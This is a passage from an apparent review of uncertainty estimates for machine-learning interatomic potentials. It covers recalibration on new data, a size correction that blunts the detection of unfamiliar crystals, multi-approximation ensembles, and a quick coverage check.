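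Data from the new source fixed most of these problems. Schmid and colleagues retrained and recalibrated their error predictors on the two most difficult datasets, which contain about 2,650 and 990 energies. Every method then tended to predict larger errors where the actual errors were larger, and the average difference between stated and actual coverage fell below 10 percentage points in almost every case. The test molecules had not appeared in the new training data, so memorisation alone does not explain the improvement.

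Correcting the spread can make it less useful for detecting unfamiliar inputs. *Does System Size Matter in Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials?* (2026) describes a trained correction for an ensemble whose uncertainty grew with the number of atoms. The correction removed most of this trend for perfect crystals, but it also lowered the uncertainty for crystals with a missing atom, which were unfamiliar to the networks. The difference in uncertainty between familiar and unfamiliar crystals therefore narrowed as the crystals became larger.

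Ensembles whose members differ in more than their seeds may transfer better. *Errors that matter* (2026) trained members on different approximations to quantum mechanics and calibrated the ensemble on experiments with simple solids and molecules. The spread remained a useful guide to reliability for the density and structure of liquids, which were not used in the calibration. Because the approximations have different errors, this spread can include some of the bias that networks trained on a single approximation would share.

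When the data come from a new source, the only check that always works is a new comparison with outcomes from that source. A quick way to do this is to count how many of 20 independent outcomes fall outside their 95 per cent intervals. If the intervals are accurate, the expected number is one. Five or more would occur by chance in only about one in 400 such counts, but in 83 per cent of them if the errors had doubled.
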